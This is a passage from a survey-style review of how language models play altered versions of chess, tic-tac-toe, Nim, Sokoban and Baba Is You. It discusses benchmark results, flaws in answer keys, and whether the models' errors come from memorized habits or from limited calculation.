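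*What Counts as Strategic Reasoning?* (Ciancarini and Pareschi, 2026) surveyed 84 groups of related chess studies on people, engines and language models. Only five groups tested whether stated reasoning matched the process behind a decision.

### Whether the models memorized a policy

Co and Konuganti interpret their results as evidence of *policy-level memorization*. A policy is a way of choosing an action in each situation. Their test looks for habits in the moves a model chooses, whereas the usual tests for memorization try to make a model reproduce passages of its training text.

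The strongest support for their interpretation is that the gap appears where the best ordinary move is a blunder and is hidden when positions are not filtered. But removing the rule changes how the model plays, which limits the interpretation, because a model that only repeated memorized moves would play the same way with or without the rule. At most, then, a habit from ordinary chess sometimes overrides the stated rule.

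That habit could come from calculating under the old rules rather than from remembering particular games or positions. Ordinary Stockfish would find the same move without consulting any recorded game. A model might likewise calculate well but slip back into treating captures as ordinary ones. Comparing the 100 positions from ordinary games with the 100 from atomic games could help distinguish these explanations. If the models recall moves from similar positions in their training text, they should probably make this blunder more often in the positions from ordinary games, since the training text contains far more of those.

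Alternatively, the atomic positions may be harder to calculate. An ordinary capture changes two squares, except when it is *en passant*, while an atomic capture can empty as many as ten. Each missing piece may open a line for a rook, bishop or queen. Whether a capture is legal can also depend on everything the explosion removes. *A Self-Trained Chess Engine for Atomic Chess* (Adolfsson, Lewis and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which White can't take a queen because the explosion would remove a black knight that shields White's king from check. If the explosion reached the black king too, the same capture would be legal and would win.

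A program can learn to play atomic chess well through training. Adolfsson and fellow undergraduates built an engine that started with no strategic knowledge. After about 450,000 games against itself, it ranked in the top 10% of atomic players on Lichess. The language models had only the rule and whatever atomic chess was in their training text, so some of their errors could be due to lack of practice.

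The filter may also produce part of the gap. Every position that passes it has at least one very serious mistake available under atomic rules, but may not have one under ordinary rules. In the position above, White is so far ahead in ordinary chess that a wasted move loses little, while the wrong capture in atomic chess loses about 50 points. A player equally skilled at both games could therefore lose more points under atomic rules. Testing a random player, or engines of similar strength in each game, on the same 200 positions would show the size of this effect.

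Deliberately choosing such positions is still legitimate. The benchmark version presents the filter as a worst-case test. The resulting ratios describe how models play when habit and rule conflict, but provide little evidence of how often that conflict arises in a normal atomic game.

### What the other mistakes would reveal

When a model plays the best move from ordinary chess, its choice fits several of these explanations, because the filter keeps only positions where that move is a blunder. The models' other mistakes could help more in telling these explanations apart.

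| Explanation | Expected mistakes other than the best ordinary move |
|---|---|
| Memorized habits from ordinary chess | Mostly other moves that people often play in similar ordinary positions |
| Calculation under the old rules | Mostly other strong ordinary moves, including unusual ones that take calculation to find |
| Atomic chess is harder to calculate | No preference for good ordinary moves; more mistakes when explosions remove many pieces; some illegal captures |
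| The filter selects costly positions | No particular kind of move, but large losses even for players that never learned ordinary chess |
| Correct explosions but the old goal | Sensible trades, but missed chances to explode the enemy king and too little protection for the model's own |

An experimenter could test for habit by comparing how often a model chooses different moves that are equally bad in atomic chess. If it more often chooses the ones that an ordinary chess engine rates highly, ordinary chess is influencing its choices. Otherwise, the difficulty of atomic chess is a better explanation for its mistakes.

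The last row of the table is the most relevant to whether a model is pursuing the wrong goal. A player that understood explosions but aimed only for checkmate would not take the knight on d5, because it would see that this loses its queen. It might instead move the queen to e1, threatening an ordinary checkmate on the back row, and overlook the quicker win on h5. Taking the knight is therefore poor evidence of a wrong goal. Repeatedly missing simple king explosions while handling other captures correctly would be much better evidence.

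### Later models

Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 appear to be the only models with published results on these positions. Their successors have been tested on ordinary chess. *LLMs ranked by Lichess Classical rating*, an online leaderboard, rates Claude Fable 5.2 at 1,867 and GPT-6 Astra at 1,864, though from only 11 and 14 games. Those ratings don't show how the newer models would play when a changed rule turns the usual best move into a blunder.

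A retest would need to publish the average losses as well as their ratio, because the ratio can rise even when a model improves under both sets of rules. GPT-5's ratio similarly rose when it reasoned more about familiar and randomly placed pieces.

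## Tic-tac-toe on new boards and in disguise

Tic-tac-toe is small enough for a program to work out every best move, so it is much easier than chess for judging how well a model plays an altered version. *TTT-Bench* (Mishra, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tests models on new boards with new winning patterns, which change the possible lines of play. *Towards Improving Sequential Decision-Making in LLM Agents via Experience Memory* (Rada and Lisý, 2026) changes only the description of the game and keeps every line of play. A model that relies on the look of a familiar board should do badly in both.

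### Four games on four boards

In each TTT-Bench game, two players take turns claiming free points, and the first to complete a winning pattern wins.

| Game | Points | What wins | Winning patterns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 9 | Three in a line | 8 |
| Double | 15 | Three in a line within either of two grids | 15 |
| Cubes | 12 | Four corners of one cube that lie in the same plane | 23 |
| Squares | 25 | Four points that form a small square, either upright or standing on a corner | 25 |

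The double board joins two ordinary grids at a shared column:

```
A  B  C  J  K
D  E  F  L  M
G  H  I  N  O
```

C-J-K wins because it lies inside the right-hand grid. B-C-J doesn't count, though it looks like a line, because it crosses from one grid into the other. In the cubes game, players claim the corners of two cubes that share a face. Each cube has 12 four-corner patterns, made up of six faces and six diagonal slices. The two cubes have 23 patterns in total because the shared face is counted only once.

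The double board keeps the goal of getting three in a line. The cubes and squares games replace the line with another pattern, so a player who kept trying to make lines would be pursuing the wrong goal. Mishra and colleagues report that nobody had described the three new games online before, so models can't have read about good play in them.

### Problems with a checkable answer

A program generates positions a few moves into each game. It discards any that a player has already won, and any in which the player who just moved has a *fork*, which is two or more ways to win on the next turn. The program then finds the right answer by checking three cases in order. If the player to move can win at once, the winning moves are the answer. If not, and the opponent is about to win, the answer is the move that blocks the win. If neither applies, the answer is any move that makes a fork. Each of the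 412 problems, about 100 per game, is one of these three types.

In this problem from the squares game, Alice (○) is to move against Bob (●). The points run from A to Y, row by row, and the letters on the board mark the free ones. Alice holds A, B and H:

```
○  ○  C  ●  E
F  G  ○  I  J
●  L  M  N  O
P  Q  R  S  T
●  V  W  X  Y
```

Neither player can complete a square on the next turn, so Alice should look for a fork. If she takes F, she needs only G to complete the upright square A-B-G-F and only L to complete the tilted square B-F-L-H. Bob can't block both. G also works, since it leaves her one point short of both A-B-G-F and B-C-H-G. The answer key accepts either move.

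The key is flawed for fork problems because it accepts only moves that make a fork immediately. In a printed problem on the ordinary board, labelled A to I from the top left, Alice holds A and H, Bob holds B and C, and Alice is to move. The key accepts G and I but marks D and F as mistakes, though both also win. If Alice plays D, she threatens to complete a line at G. Bob must take G, and he then threatens E. Alice takes E and now threatens both F and I, and Bob can't block both. F wins whatever Bob replies. The centre is the only free cell that doesn't win.

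A model can also get credit without understanding the position. In another printed problem, Alice holds A, C and D, Bob holds B and G, and Bob can win by taking H. Most models took the centre instead, which stops Alice from making a fork but gives up the win. The model LIMO answered H but wrote that Alice could then draw by taking I, when in fact Bob would win at once by taking E.

### Scores on the new boards

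The models received each problem as text, with the rules and a list of the moves so far. Mishra and colleagues had each open model answer every problem 16 times and averaged the results, but DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's o3-mini answered each problem only once. The table gives the percentage of correct answers for six of the models and their scores on MATH 500 (school mathematics problems) and AIME 2024 (a much harder competition).

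| Model | Ordinary | Double | Cubes | Squares | MATH 500 | AIME 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 88.9 | 72.0 | 58.9 | 75.8 | 97.3 | 79.8 |
| o3-mini, medium effort | 79.6 | 83.0 | 52.2 | 75.0 | 97.3 | 79.6 |
| QwQ-32B | 92.0 | 78.1 | 60.1 | 60.1 | 95.0 | 79.2 |
| EXAONE-Deep-32B | 89.1 | 71.3 | 51.5 | 60.4 | 95.0 | 70.0 |
| EXAONE-Deep-2.4B | 76.8 | 44.5 | 40.4 | 45.7 | 91.6 | 52.3 |
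| DeepScaleR-1.5B | 23.0 | 16.5 | 23.0 | 8.2 | 87.4 | 40.6 |

On average, the models scored 41 percentage points lower on the games than on MATH 500 and 5 points lower than on AIME 2024. Mishra and colleagues find it surprising that models good at hard mathematics fail at games that children can play. But scores on unrelated tests have no common scale, and mathematics problems are much more common in these models' training. Comparing one model's scores across the boards is more useful. Nearly all the models did best on the ordinary board. o3-mini did slightly better on the double board, but it answered each problem only once.

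The three types of problem help to explain the drop. These are QwQ-32B's scores:

| Type of problem | Ordinary | Double | Cubes | Squares |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Win at once | 98.1 | 96.1 | 63.1 | 75.6 |
| Block the opponent | 95.8 | 95.6 | 72.3 | 91.3 |
| Make a fork | 82.4 | 51.4 | 49.5 | 36.8 |

On the double board, QwQ-32B found immediate wins and blocks almost as reliably as on the ordinary one, so it could read the new board and apply the new list of lines. Nearly all of the drop came from forks, which require looking further ahead. The flawed key may exaggerate that drop, since a larger board probably has more winning moves that are missing from the key.

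In the cubes game, by contrast, finding an immediate win takes no planning, only seeing which four corners lie in a plane, yet QwQ-32B still missed more than a third of the wins. Misreading the board is the most likely cause. In one printed answer, a 32-billion-parameter model trained on DeepSeek-R1's outputs chose a corner to stop Alice from completing a face, although Bob already held another corner of that face. Mishra and colleagues acknowledge that describing a spatial game only in words may make it harder in this way.

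There is little sign that models pursued the wrong goal. In a printed squares problem that QwQ-32B got wrong, it reasoned about squares, not lines. It blocked a square where Alice held only two corners, and so missed a fork that would have won the game for Bob.

### Training a model on the same games

In *When Reasoning Narrows the Move*, Sha, Tan and Simchi-Levi (2026) trained Qwen3-8B, a small open model, on positions from these four games, with a slightly broader rule for tilted squares. Some versions learned one best move for each position, and others learned all the best moves. Some also learned to write out an analysis before moving. The researchers tested each version on 200 positions per game, half of them new, and sampled eight answers for each position.

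The study was mainly about how varied the model's moves were. Letting the model reason before it moved reduced the variety in 21 of 24 comparisons, and in the other three the variety was already close to zero. Reasoning substantially improved accuracy only in ordinary tic-tac-toe. In the three new games, it either made little difference to accuracy or reduced it. Reasoning may have helped the model retrieve what it had learned about tic-tac-toe in training, but the new games may also have been too difficult for such a small model to work out.

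Training on one best move per position raised accuracy, especially on the positions used in training. It also made the model give the same move almost every time, even where several were equally good. A more accurate player must become somewhat less varied, because it stops making bad moves. To allow for this, Sha and colleagues calculated the greatest variety possible at each level of accuracy. In a position with *n* legal moves, *k* of them best, a model that picks a best move with probability *p* can have an entropy of at most

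H_max = h(p) + p log₂ k + (1 − p) log₂(n − k),

where *h(p)* is the entropy of a yes-or-no choice with probability *p*. If two of five legal moves are best, a perfect player that chooses evenly between them has an entropy of 1 bit, while a perfect player that always makes the same one has an entropy of 0.

The trained models fell well below this limit, often early in training, before they were accurate. A model that settles on one move before it can distinguish good moves from bad ones seems to be copying a preference. Repetition alone doesn't prove recall, though, since a program that calculates perfectly can also break ties the same way every time. Training on all the best moves preserved more variety, and combining it with written analysis kept accuracy competitive.

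Better instructions could not replace this training. An automatic method for improving prompts made the untrained model stronger at tic-tac-toe, but it still played worse than a program that only takes immediate wins and blocks immediate losses. The model also became much more predictable, and the number of different games it played in 200 games against a simple opponent fell from 96 to 6.

Sha and colleagues trained a separate model for each game, so their study doesn't show whether skill learned on one board carries over to another.

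### Tic-tac-toe as a race to 15

Rada and Lisý's main disguise is the number-picking version of tic-tac-toe, in which the first player to hold three numbers from 1 to 9 that add up to 15 wins. Exactly eight trios do so:

1-5-9, 1-6-8, 2-4-9, 2-5-8, 2-6-7, 3-4-8, 3-5-7 and 4-5-6.

These trios are the eight lines of a *magic square*, a grid in which every row, column and diagonal adds up to the same total, so picking a number is the same as marking its cell.

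Suppose that the first player picks 5 and the opponent picks 7. The first player picks 2 and threatens to win with 8, so the opponent takes 8. The first player then picks 4. On the magic square, the game looks like this:

```
2  7  6        X  O  6
9  5  1        9  X  1
4  3  8        X  3  O
```

The first player can now win with 9, because 2 + 4 + 9 = 15, or with 6, because 4 + 5 + 6 = 15. Someone who sees only the numbers has to find these two wins by adding, while someone who sees the square recognizes an ordinary fork in the left-hand column and a diagonal.

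There are three other disguises. The mildest replaces X and O with B and W and leaves out the name of the game. Another adds 5 to every number, so players pick numbers from 6 to 14 and need a total of 30. The last is a story in which players claim jump lengths from 1 to 9 and try to cross a river 15 units wide in exactly three jumps.

Nine models each played 100 games of every version against a perfect opponent, moving first in half of them. Rada and Lisý used high reasoning effort wherever a model offered the setting. They counted a move as correct if a perfect player could have made it, and left out positions in which every move was equally good. The table gives the percentage of correct moves, followed in brackets by the percentage of reasoning summaries that named the game as tic-tac-toe.

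| Tier | Model | Ordinary | Renamed marks | Sum to 15 | Sum to 30 | River |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Efficient | GPT-5 nano | 88.0 | 87.1 (83) | 88.8 (93) | 78.5 (42) | 84.4 (48) |
| Efficient | Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 95.6 | 95.0 (100) | 99.1 (92) | 99.1 (26) | 70.3 (19) |
| Efficient | GPT-OSS 120B | 90.1 | 88.7 (94) | 90.1 (95) | 77.9 (54) | 83.5 (74) |
| Intermediate | GPT-5 mini | 92.2 | 92.3 (36) | 96.7 (59) | 97.1 (58) | 95.3 (86) |
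| Intermediate | Gemini 3 Flash | 99.5 | 100 (99) | 100 (83) | 99.5 (41) | 100 (76) |
| Intermediate | Qwen 3.5 122B | 94.9 | 95.6 (100) | 100 (100) | 98.6 (63) | 72.1 (44) |
| Frontier | GPT-5.4 | 98.1 | 97.1 (49) | 100 (58) | 99.5 (44) | 99.1 (71) |
| Frontier | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 100 | 100 (98) | 100 (99) | 100 (83) | 100 (98) |
| Frontier | GLM-5.2 | 95.7 | 98.2 (42) | 100 (91) | 93.7 (28) | 95.9 (76) |

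No model played the race to 15 worse than ordinary tic-tac-toe, and most played it better. Rada and Lisý attribute the models' good results to the magic square being well known. But Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, GPT-5 mini and Qwen 3.5 played the less familiar race to 30 better than the ordinary game too. Adding three numbers may be easier for a language model than reading lines on a text board.

These results count against simple recall of board pictures. A list of claimed numbers doesn't look like any tic-tac-toe board, so the recaller among the four imaginary players would have no remembered picture to match it to. Yet five of the nine models made at least 93% of their moves correctly in every disguise, except that GPT-5 mini made 92.3% correctly in the mildest one.

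Rada and Lisý describe performance as largely unaffected by the disguises, which is fair for the frontier models but less so for the weaker ones. In the river story, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite's error rate rose from 4.4% to 29.7% and Qwen 3.5's from 5.1% to 27.9%. GPT-5 nano and GPT-OSS had the most trouble with the race to 30, and no single disguise caused problems for all the weaker models.

The models also used more tokens when the game was disguised. GPT-5.4 averaged 807 tokens per move in the ordinary game and 3,588 in the river story, while GLM-5.2 averaged 3,772 and 13,868. They may have used the extra tokens to translate the story back into tic-tac-toe, or to calculate within the story itself.

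### What recognizing the game can explain

A model that recognizes the race to 15 as tic-tac-toe can draw the magic square and then recall what to do. Rada and Lisý acknowledge that once a model recognizes the game, they can't rule out that it uses memorized positions or strategies. The true recognition rates may also be higher than the published ones, because a model can recognize a game without naming it.

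The race to 30 is the best evidence against this explanation. Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite named tic-tac-toe in only about a quarter of its summaries but made 99.1% of its moves correctly. Across the nine models, those that named the game more often in that version didn't consistently play it better.

The results from the river story fit the recall explanation better. The two models whose play suffered most there were also the two that named the game least often. This doesn't prove that recognition helped the others, because a more capable model may be better at both recognizing the game and playing it. It would be more informative to compare each model's moves when it named tic-tac-toe with its moves when it didn't. If it played equally well on both, recognition would matter little.

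Rada and Lisý ran the same kind of test with Nim, in which players take turns removing any number of stones from one pile. Their games started with piles of 1, 3, 5 and 7, and whoever took the last stone lost. Perfect play follows a rule that uses binary numbers:

```
1 = 0 0 1
3 = 0 1 1
5 = 1 0 1
7 = 1 1 1
```

If every column contains an even number of ones, as here, the player to move loses against perfect play. The other player wins by restoring even columns after every move, until only one pile has more than one stone. The winner then reduces that pile to leave an odd number of single stones.

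One disguise replaced the stones with the brightness of light bulbs, another had players add stones until the piles reached fixed sizes, and a third told a story about four characters escaping from danger. The frontier models' moves were at or near 100% correct in all three versions. Adding stones instead of removing them caused the largest declines, with GPT-OSS falling from 98.0% to 91.7%. GPT-5.4 made every move correctly in that version but named Nim in only 76% of its summaries.

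The ordinary Nim games also give some evidence about goals. A player trying to take the last stone would play the same way as one trying to avoid it until the end, but would then leave an even number of single stones and lose. Six of the nine models won all 50 games in which they moved second, so they were playing to avoid the last stone, as instructed. They may not have had to overcome a habit to do so, because Nim is commonly played both ways, with the last stone winning or losing.

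### New boards and disguises compared

TTT-Bench tested reasoning models from early 2025 and before, most with 32 billion parameters or fewer, while Rada and Lisý tested newer models, including some of the leading ones of early and mid-2026. Progress between these two groups of models could partly explain why performance dropped on new boards but stayed stable when the game was disguised.

If the pattern holds within a single model, at least two kinds of player could produce it. A player that recalls strategies could recognize the disguised game and play from memory, but it would have no strategy to recall for two joined cubes. A player that calculates only a few moves ahead would also be unaffected by a disguise, because the calculation stays the same, but it would struggle on larger boards, where there is more to calculate.

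Results from Connect Four give some support to the idea that the models' calculation is limited. The game is well known, and Rada and Lisý presented it without any disguise. GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GLM-5.2 each played ten games against a moderately strong search program and lost all of them, after an average of about ten moves of their own. Familiarity with the game was evidently not enough to avoid losing. QwQ-32B's results on the double board also suggest limited calculation, since it found immediate wins and blocks but missed many forks.

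Familiar positions may still help some models. GPT-OSS drew 80 of 100 ordinary tic-tac-toe games against the perfect opponent but only 68 against a weaker one that sometimes makes mistakes. Most of the difference came from illegal or unreadable answers, which rose from 8 to 23. Rada and Lisý suggest the weaker opponent led the game into positions rarer in the training text. No other model showed this pattern clearly.

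A better test would change the game's structure without making the board bigger. For example, wrapping the edges of a tic-tac-toe board adds winning lines that a model would overlook if it recalled the usual strategy.

### When three in a row loses

Misère tic-tac-toe, in which completing a line loses, would test goal-directed play more directly. No published study appears to have a language model play it, but in two studies models answer other questions about games of this kind.

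Collins, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Language Models' Evaluations of Games*, asked models to predict the results of 121 tic-tac-toe variants before any play. The full list, in *People use fast and flat simulation to reason about new games* (2025), includes games on boards of several sizes in which three in a row loses. The researchers could estimate the result of perfect play for 78 of the variants. GPT-5's predictions were close to that estimate for 88% of those variants, compared with about 60% for GPT-4 and 69% for people new to the games. These figures combine all kinds of variant, so they don't measure how well the models understood the ones with a reversed goal.

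Alam (2026), in *Beyond Perception Errors*, tested the reversed goal on its own by showing models finished boards and asking who had won or lost. The boards stayed the same, and only the prompt changed whether three in a row won or lost. The 14 models, all able to read images, included GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Alam repeated the test with "winner" and "loser" replaced by meaningless tags such as KAP and POM, and again with the tags defined as a favourable and an unfavourable outcome. The table shows the models' average percentage of correct answers for tic-tac-toe, where guessing scores 50%.

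| Wording | Three in a row wins | Three in a row loses |
|---|---|---|
| Winner and loser | 65.7 | 55.5 |
| Winner and loser, with step-by-step reasoning | 85.6 | 76.4 |
| Meaningless tags | 64.8 | 63.9 |
| Meaningless tags, with step-by-step reasoning | 84.2 | 84.8 |
| Tags defined as good and bad | 64.6 | 53.0 |
| Tags defined as good and bad, with step-by-step reasoning | 84.0 | 80.8 |

With meaningless tags, the models did about equally well under both rules, so the board was no harder to read when three in a row lost. The gap returned when the tags stood for good and bad outcomes. The models seem to have had trouble treating three in a row as bad, even though the prompt stated the rule and did not name the game. The gap was similar when the board was text instead of an image, at 69.8% against 58.5%. GPT-5.2 scored well above average but still fell from 93.7% to 86.0%.

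Training can strengthen this bias toward one rule. After Alam trained two small Qwen models on boards with only one of the rules, they did better under that rule and worse under the opposite one. Training them on both rules in tic-tac-toe and Reversi improved their answers in Connect Four and Dots and Boxes under both rules.

A model that answers Alam's question correctly, naming the loser of a finished game, could still complete a line of its own out of habit when it plays. An experiment that has models play would need well-chosen positions, because some ordinary habits are also right in misère tic-tac-toe. For example, the first player can always avoid losing by taking the centre and then answering each move with the cell directly opposite. Any filled line through the centre would contain a mark from each player, and any other line the first player completed would mirror one that the opponent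 had already completed. An opening move in the centre therefore can't show which goal a model is pursuing.

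## Sokoban and Baba Is You with altered moves and rules

Sokoban is a single-player puzzle from Japan, unlike most of the games so far, which have an opponent. The player walks around a small warehouse and pushes boxes onto marked targets. Under the rules in *Solvable Sokoban Without a Solver via Diffusion* (2026), the player can push one box at a time into an empty square and can never pull, so a bad push is often permanent.

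In this level, # is a wall, P the player, X a box and O its target:

```
#  #  #  #  #  #
#  _  _  _  _  #
#  _  X  _  O  #
#  _  P  _  _  #
#  #  #  #  #  #
```

If the player moves up, the box ends up against the top wall and the level becomes unsolvable. To push the box back down, the player would have to stand inside the wall, so the box can only slide along the top row, which has no target. The correct solution is left, up, right, right, which takes the player round to the box's left side and pushes it onto the target. With several boxes, the order of pushes also matters, because one box can block the way to another.

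### The same moves under new names

The mildest alteration renames the four moves without changing the puzzle. Lin, Sang and colleagues (2025) used it in *Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization* to study *supervised fine-tuning*, the further training of an existing model on questions paired with correct answers. They trained two small open models, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, on 3,981 positions from one-box Sokoban levels on a 6-by-6 grid. A search program had labelled each position with a good next move. During training, the moves were always called up, down, left and right.

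Some tests renamed the moves in the prompt as the numbers 1 to 4, the letters A to D, or the arbitrary symbols *, &, 1 and M. This is a disguise, like the number-picking version of tic-tac-toe. Other tests kept the usual names but used a 10-by-10 grid, two boxes, or both. The table shows the percentage of levels that Qwen solved within 30 steps after different kinds of training.

| Training | Usual words | Letters | Numbers | Symbols | Larger grid | Two boxes | Both |
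|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers only | 98 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 64 | 35 | 19 |
| Answers, varied names | 91 | 92 | 89 | 84 | 53 | 33 | 9 |
| Written reasoning | 100 | 73 | 80 | 22 | 53 | 57 | 28 |
| Written reasoning, varied names | 100 | 97 | 98 | 100 | 74 | 58 | 40 |
| Reinforcement learning | 90 | 76 | 69 | 55 | 34 | 36 | 10 |

After training on answers only, Qwen's score fell from 98% to zero when the moves had new names. Lin and colleagues then tested it in what they call a fake environment, where the prompt told the model to answer with numbers but the program running the game accepted only the old words. Qwen solved 93% of these levels because it was still choosing good moves and calling them up, down, left and right. Its earlier score of zero is therefore not evidence that it had memorized its training levels.

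The researchers blame the fixed wording of the training prompts. The sentence that named the moves was the same in every example, even though the board changed, so the models could do well without reading it. Early in training, the models usually answered with the new names when asked to, but they lost this ability as training went on, so training itself caused the failure.

To fix this, the researchers picked four random words as names for the moves in each training example and stated in the prompt what each one meant. A model trained this way has to read the instruction to get the answer right. After this training, Qwen solved between 84% and 92% of the levels with renamed moves, and its score in the fake environment fell to zero. Llama's results were similar.

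Varied names did not improve results on the larger levels, but adding written reasoning to the training examples did. The reasoning came from a Qwen3-8B model that had already learned the game through rewards. The two methods worked best together. Varied names make the model read the instruction, and written reasoning helps it plan. The drop on larger levels is weak evidence of recall, since those levels are harder for any player and the 30-step limit leaves less room for detours.

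An earlier study by Chu and colleagues concluded that supervised training leads to memorization and reinforcement learning to general skill. In the table, models trained with reinforcement learning handle renamed moves far better than models trained on answers alone, but worse than models given supervised training with varied names. Llama solved only 43% of even the ordinary levels after reinforcement learning. All these scores are somewhat inflated, because the researchers picked the version of each model with the best average over the same tests.

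Lin and colleagues also tried a change that alters the puzzle itself. In their card game, General Points, the player combines four card values into a sum that equals 24. Jacks, queens and kings counted as 10 in training and as 5 or 7 in the test. This change is goal-preserving, because the target is still 24 but different sums reach it. After training on answers only, Llama's score fell from 71% to zero. It got 68% when the researchers scored its answers as if the face cards were still worth 10, so it was mostly solving the puzzle correctly with the old values, although the prompt gave new ones. Training on written reasoning raised its score under the new values above 90%, even without varied prompts.

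### Corridors with only one way to go

Larger levels are harder in several ways at once. Monti, Nicolini and colleagues (2026), in *SokoBench*, removed nearly all of them except length. Each of their levels is a straight corridor one square wide, with the player at one end, the target at the other and a box in between:

```
#  #  #  #  #  #  #  #  #  #
#  P  _  _  X  _  _  _  O  #
#  #  #  #  #  #  #  #  #  #
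```

The player has no decisions to make and only needs to move right six times to put the box on the target. The corridors ranged from 5 to 100 squares, and each appeared in four orientations. Three reasoning models from 2025 (DeepSeek-R1, GPT-5-mini and GPT-OSS 120B) saw one solved example and then had to write out the whole solution in one go. They tried each corridor eight times.

Accuracy was fairly high for short corridors, fell quickly at intermediate lengths and nearly vanished for long ones. Monti and colleagues put the limit at about 25 to 30 moves. They think the models mostly lost count of the squares. If a model miscounts each square with probability *p*, its chance of getting a corridor of length ℓ right is roughly

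(1 − *p*)^ℓ.

With an error rate of 2% per square, that gives an accuracy of about 82% for 10 squares, 55% for 30 and 13% for 100. This shows why small errors ruin long answers, but a constant error rate doesn't fit the whole pattern. It would make accuracy fall fastest at the start, whereas the models held up on short corridors and then dropped, so their error rate probably grew with length. GPT-5-mini also had an unexplained peak in accuracy at around 50 squares, which the researchers suspect comes from memorization.

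The scoring makes these failures look worse than they would be in a real game, because an answer counted only if it matched the correct sequence exactly. In a real game, pressing "right" once too often would only bump the box against the wall after the level was already solved. Some answers also put the player on the target square itself. One extra move would produce this result, because Monti and colleagues calculated the final position without regard to obstacles, but they took it as a sign that the models were ignoring the rules about walls and boxes. A player that saw the board after every move, as Lin and colleagues' models did, would not need to count moves.

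The models also did worse on vertical corridors than on horizontal ones, although rotating a Sokoban level changes only the directions of the moves. A vertical corridor written as text puts each square on its own line, and the researchers suspect that the many line breaks make it hard to read.

The clearest sign of misreading, the fault of one of the four imaginary players, comes from an experiment in which GPT-5-mini didn't have to plan. It described each corridor in a formal planning language, PDDL, and a conventional planning program then found the solution. This improved the results only modestly. Only seven of the 320 attempts failed because of faulty syntax. In many of the others, GPT-5-mini gave the wrong corridor length, and the planner correctly solved the corridor as described.

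Other failures look more like a breakdown in reasoning. On the longest corridors, the models often repeated the same step until they reached their 32,768-token limit.

### Plans inside a Sokoban network

A score shows whether a player solved the level but not how it chose its moves. To study how, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, examined the internals of a network that plays only Sokoban. The network, which isn't a language model, learned through rewards over 250 million steps on 8-by-8 levels with four boxes. Its designers gave it neither a search procedure nor a simulator of the game, so it could have learned a large collection of quick reactions to familiar patterns.

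The researchers counted the network as planning only if it formed sequences of future actions, evaluated them by their predicted consequences, and used them in choosing its moves.

To look for such sequences, they trained *probes*, simple classifiers that read a network's internal activity. For each square of the board, one probe predicted whether the network would later push a box off that square, and in which direction. Another predicted the player's path in the same way. Both predicted far better than probes given only the board, so the network's activity contained information about its future moves. The predictions, drawn as arrows on the board, usually formed connected routes from boxes to targets.

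The network built its routes gradually, extending them forward from the boxes and backward from the targets, often several at once. In one level, it first planned to push a box down a short corridor, where the box would have cut the player off from another box. Within a few rounds of computation, it replaced this route with a longer one that worked. When the researchers made the network stand still for five steps before its first move, its plans became more accurate.

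A probe might pick up information that the network never uses. Bush and colleagues therefore changed the plans directly and watched what happened to the play. The activity *g* at a square is a list of 32 numbers, and each possible prediction has its own direction *w* in that space. Adding one to the other,

*g*′ = *g* + *w*,

pushes the network towards that prediction. In levels with a short route and a long one, they added "never" along the short route and an arrow at the start of the long one. The intervention counted as a success if the network still solved the level but took the long way round.

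When the choice concerned the player's path, this worked in 90% to 99% of cases, depending on the layer of the network, compared with 28% to 34% for random changes of similar size. When the choice concerned a box's route, it worked in 56% to 81% of cases, compared with 4% to 32% for random changes. The plans therefore help determine what the network does.

These plans also appeared in levels unlike those in training. In levels with five or six boxes, the network still formed routes that joined boxes to targets. Bush and colleagues give examples but no success rate, though earlier work had shown that networks of this type can solve levels with extra boxes. The network also formed plans in levels that contained no player, where it could not move anything, although it sometimes lost them after a while.

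The network found another route when a new wall blocked the one it had planned, but it sometimes kept to its old route when a wall disappeared and opened a shortcut. Because the old route still worked, counting solved levels would not have revealed the missed shortcut.

A probe can also help to show whether a player failed because it formed no plan, formed a bad one, or didn't carry out a good one, even when these failures look the same in the results. In this case, the probe can't show how the network would respond to a new goal. The network takes no instructions, and nobody changed what counted as success, so its goal of getting boxes onto targets may be as fixed as Stockfish's goal of checkmate.

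### Sokoban with different physics

No research paper seems to have tested a language model on Sokoban after telling it that it can pull boxes or push two at once. Sokoban prompts for language models generally keep the usual rule for moving boxes, and the one in *ViSkill* (2026), from October, still includes the words "can't pull". *Towards Explainable Goal Recognition Using Weight of Evidence (WoE)* (2024) let the player push several boxes together, but it used a conventional planning program to study how to infer a player's goal.

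Such a test would need new levels. If pulling is only an extra option, every ordinary solution still works, so a model could ignore the new rule. The level at the start of this section becomes a useful test if the box begins in the top row, directly above its original square. The level then can't be solved under the usual rules, but with pulling, the player can step below the box, pull it down one row and push it to the target as before. A model that called this level impossible would be applying the old rule.

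A version in which the player could pull but not push would be stricter, because every habit of pushing would then fail.

### Baba Is You, where the rules are on the board

Baba Is You, a related puzzle game by the Finnish developer Arvi Teikari, lets the player change the rules. They are written on blocks that lie on the board among the other objects. Three blocks in a row, such as WALL IS STOP, make a rule. If the player pushes one of these blocks out of the row, the rule no longer applies and the player can move through walls.

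The blocks can change almost anything in the game. BABA IS YOU means that the player controls Baba, a small white creature. If the player changes it to ROCK IS YOU, they control the rocks instead. FLAG IS WIN makes the flag the goal, and replacing the word FLAG changes the goal. In the terms used here, breaking WALL IS STOP is a goal-preserving change and replacing FLAG IS WIN is a goal-altering one.

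*Baba Is AI* (Cloos, Jens and colleagues, 2024) is an early test for language models built from a simplified version of the game. One of its levels has a wall down the middle and no complete rule for winning. The player must push a block out of WALL IS STOP, push DOOR to make DOOR IS WIN, and then walk to the door. After ten solved examples, the models saw a picture of the level and answered with a plan made up of steps like these.

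In the simplest levels, the player only had to walk to the object that the rule named as winning. GPT-4o chose correctly every time, even when the level contained a second object and an unused word as decoys. It could therefore work out its goal from the board, at least when it had no strong habit of choosing another object. All three models did worse when a decoy was part of a complete rule, such as DOOR IS WIN in a level without a door.

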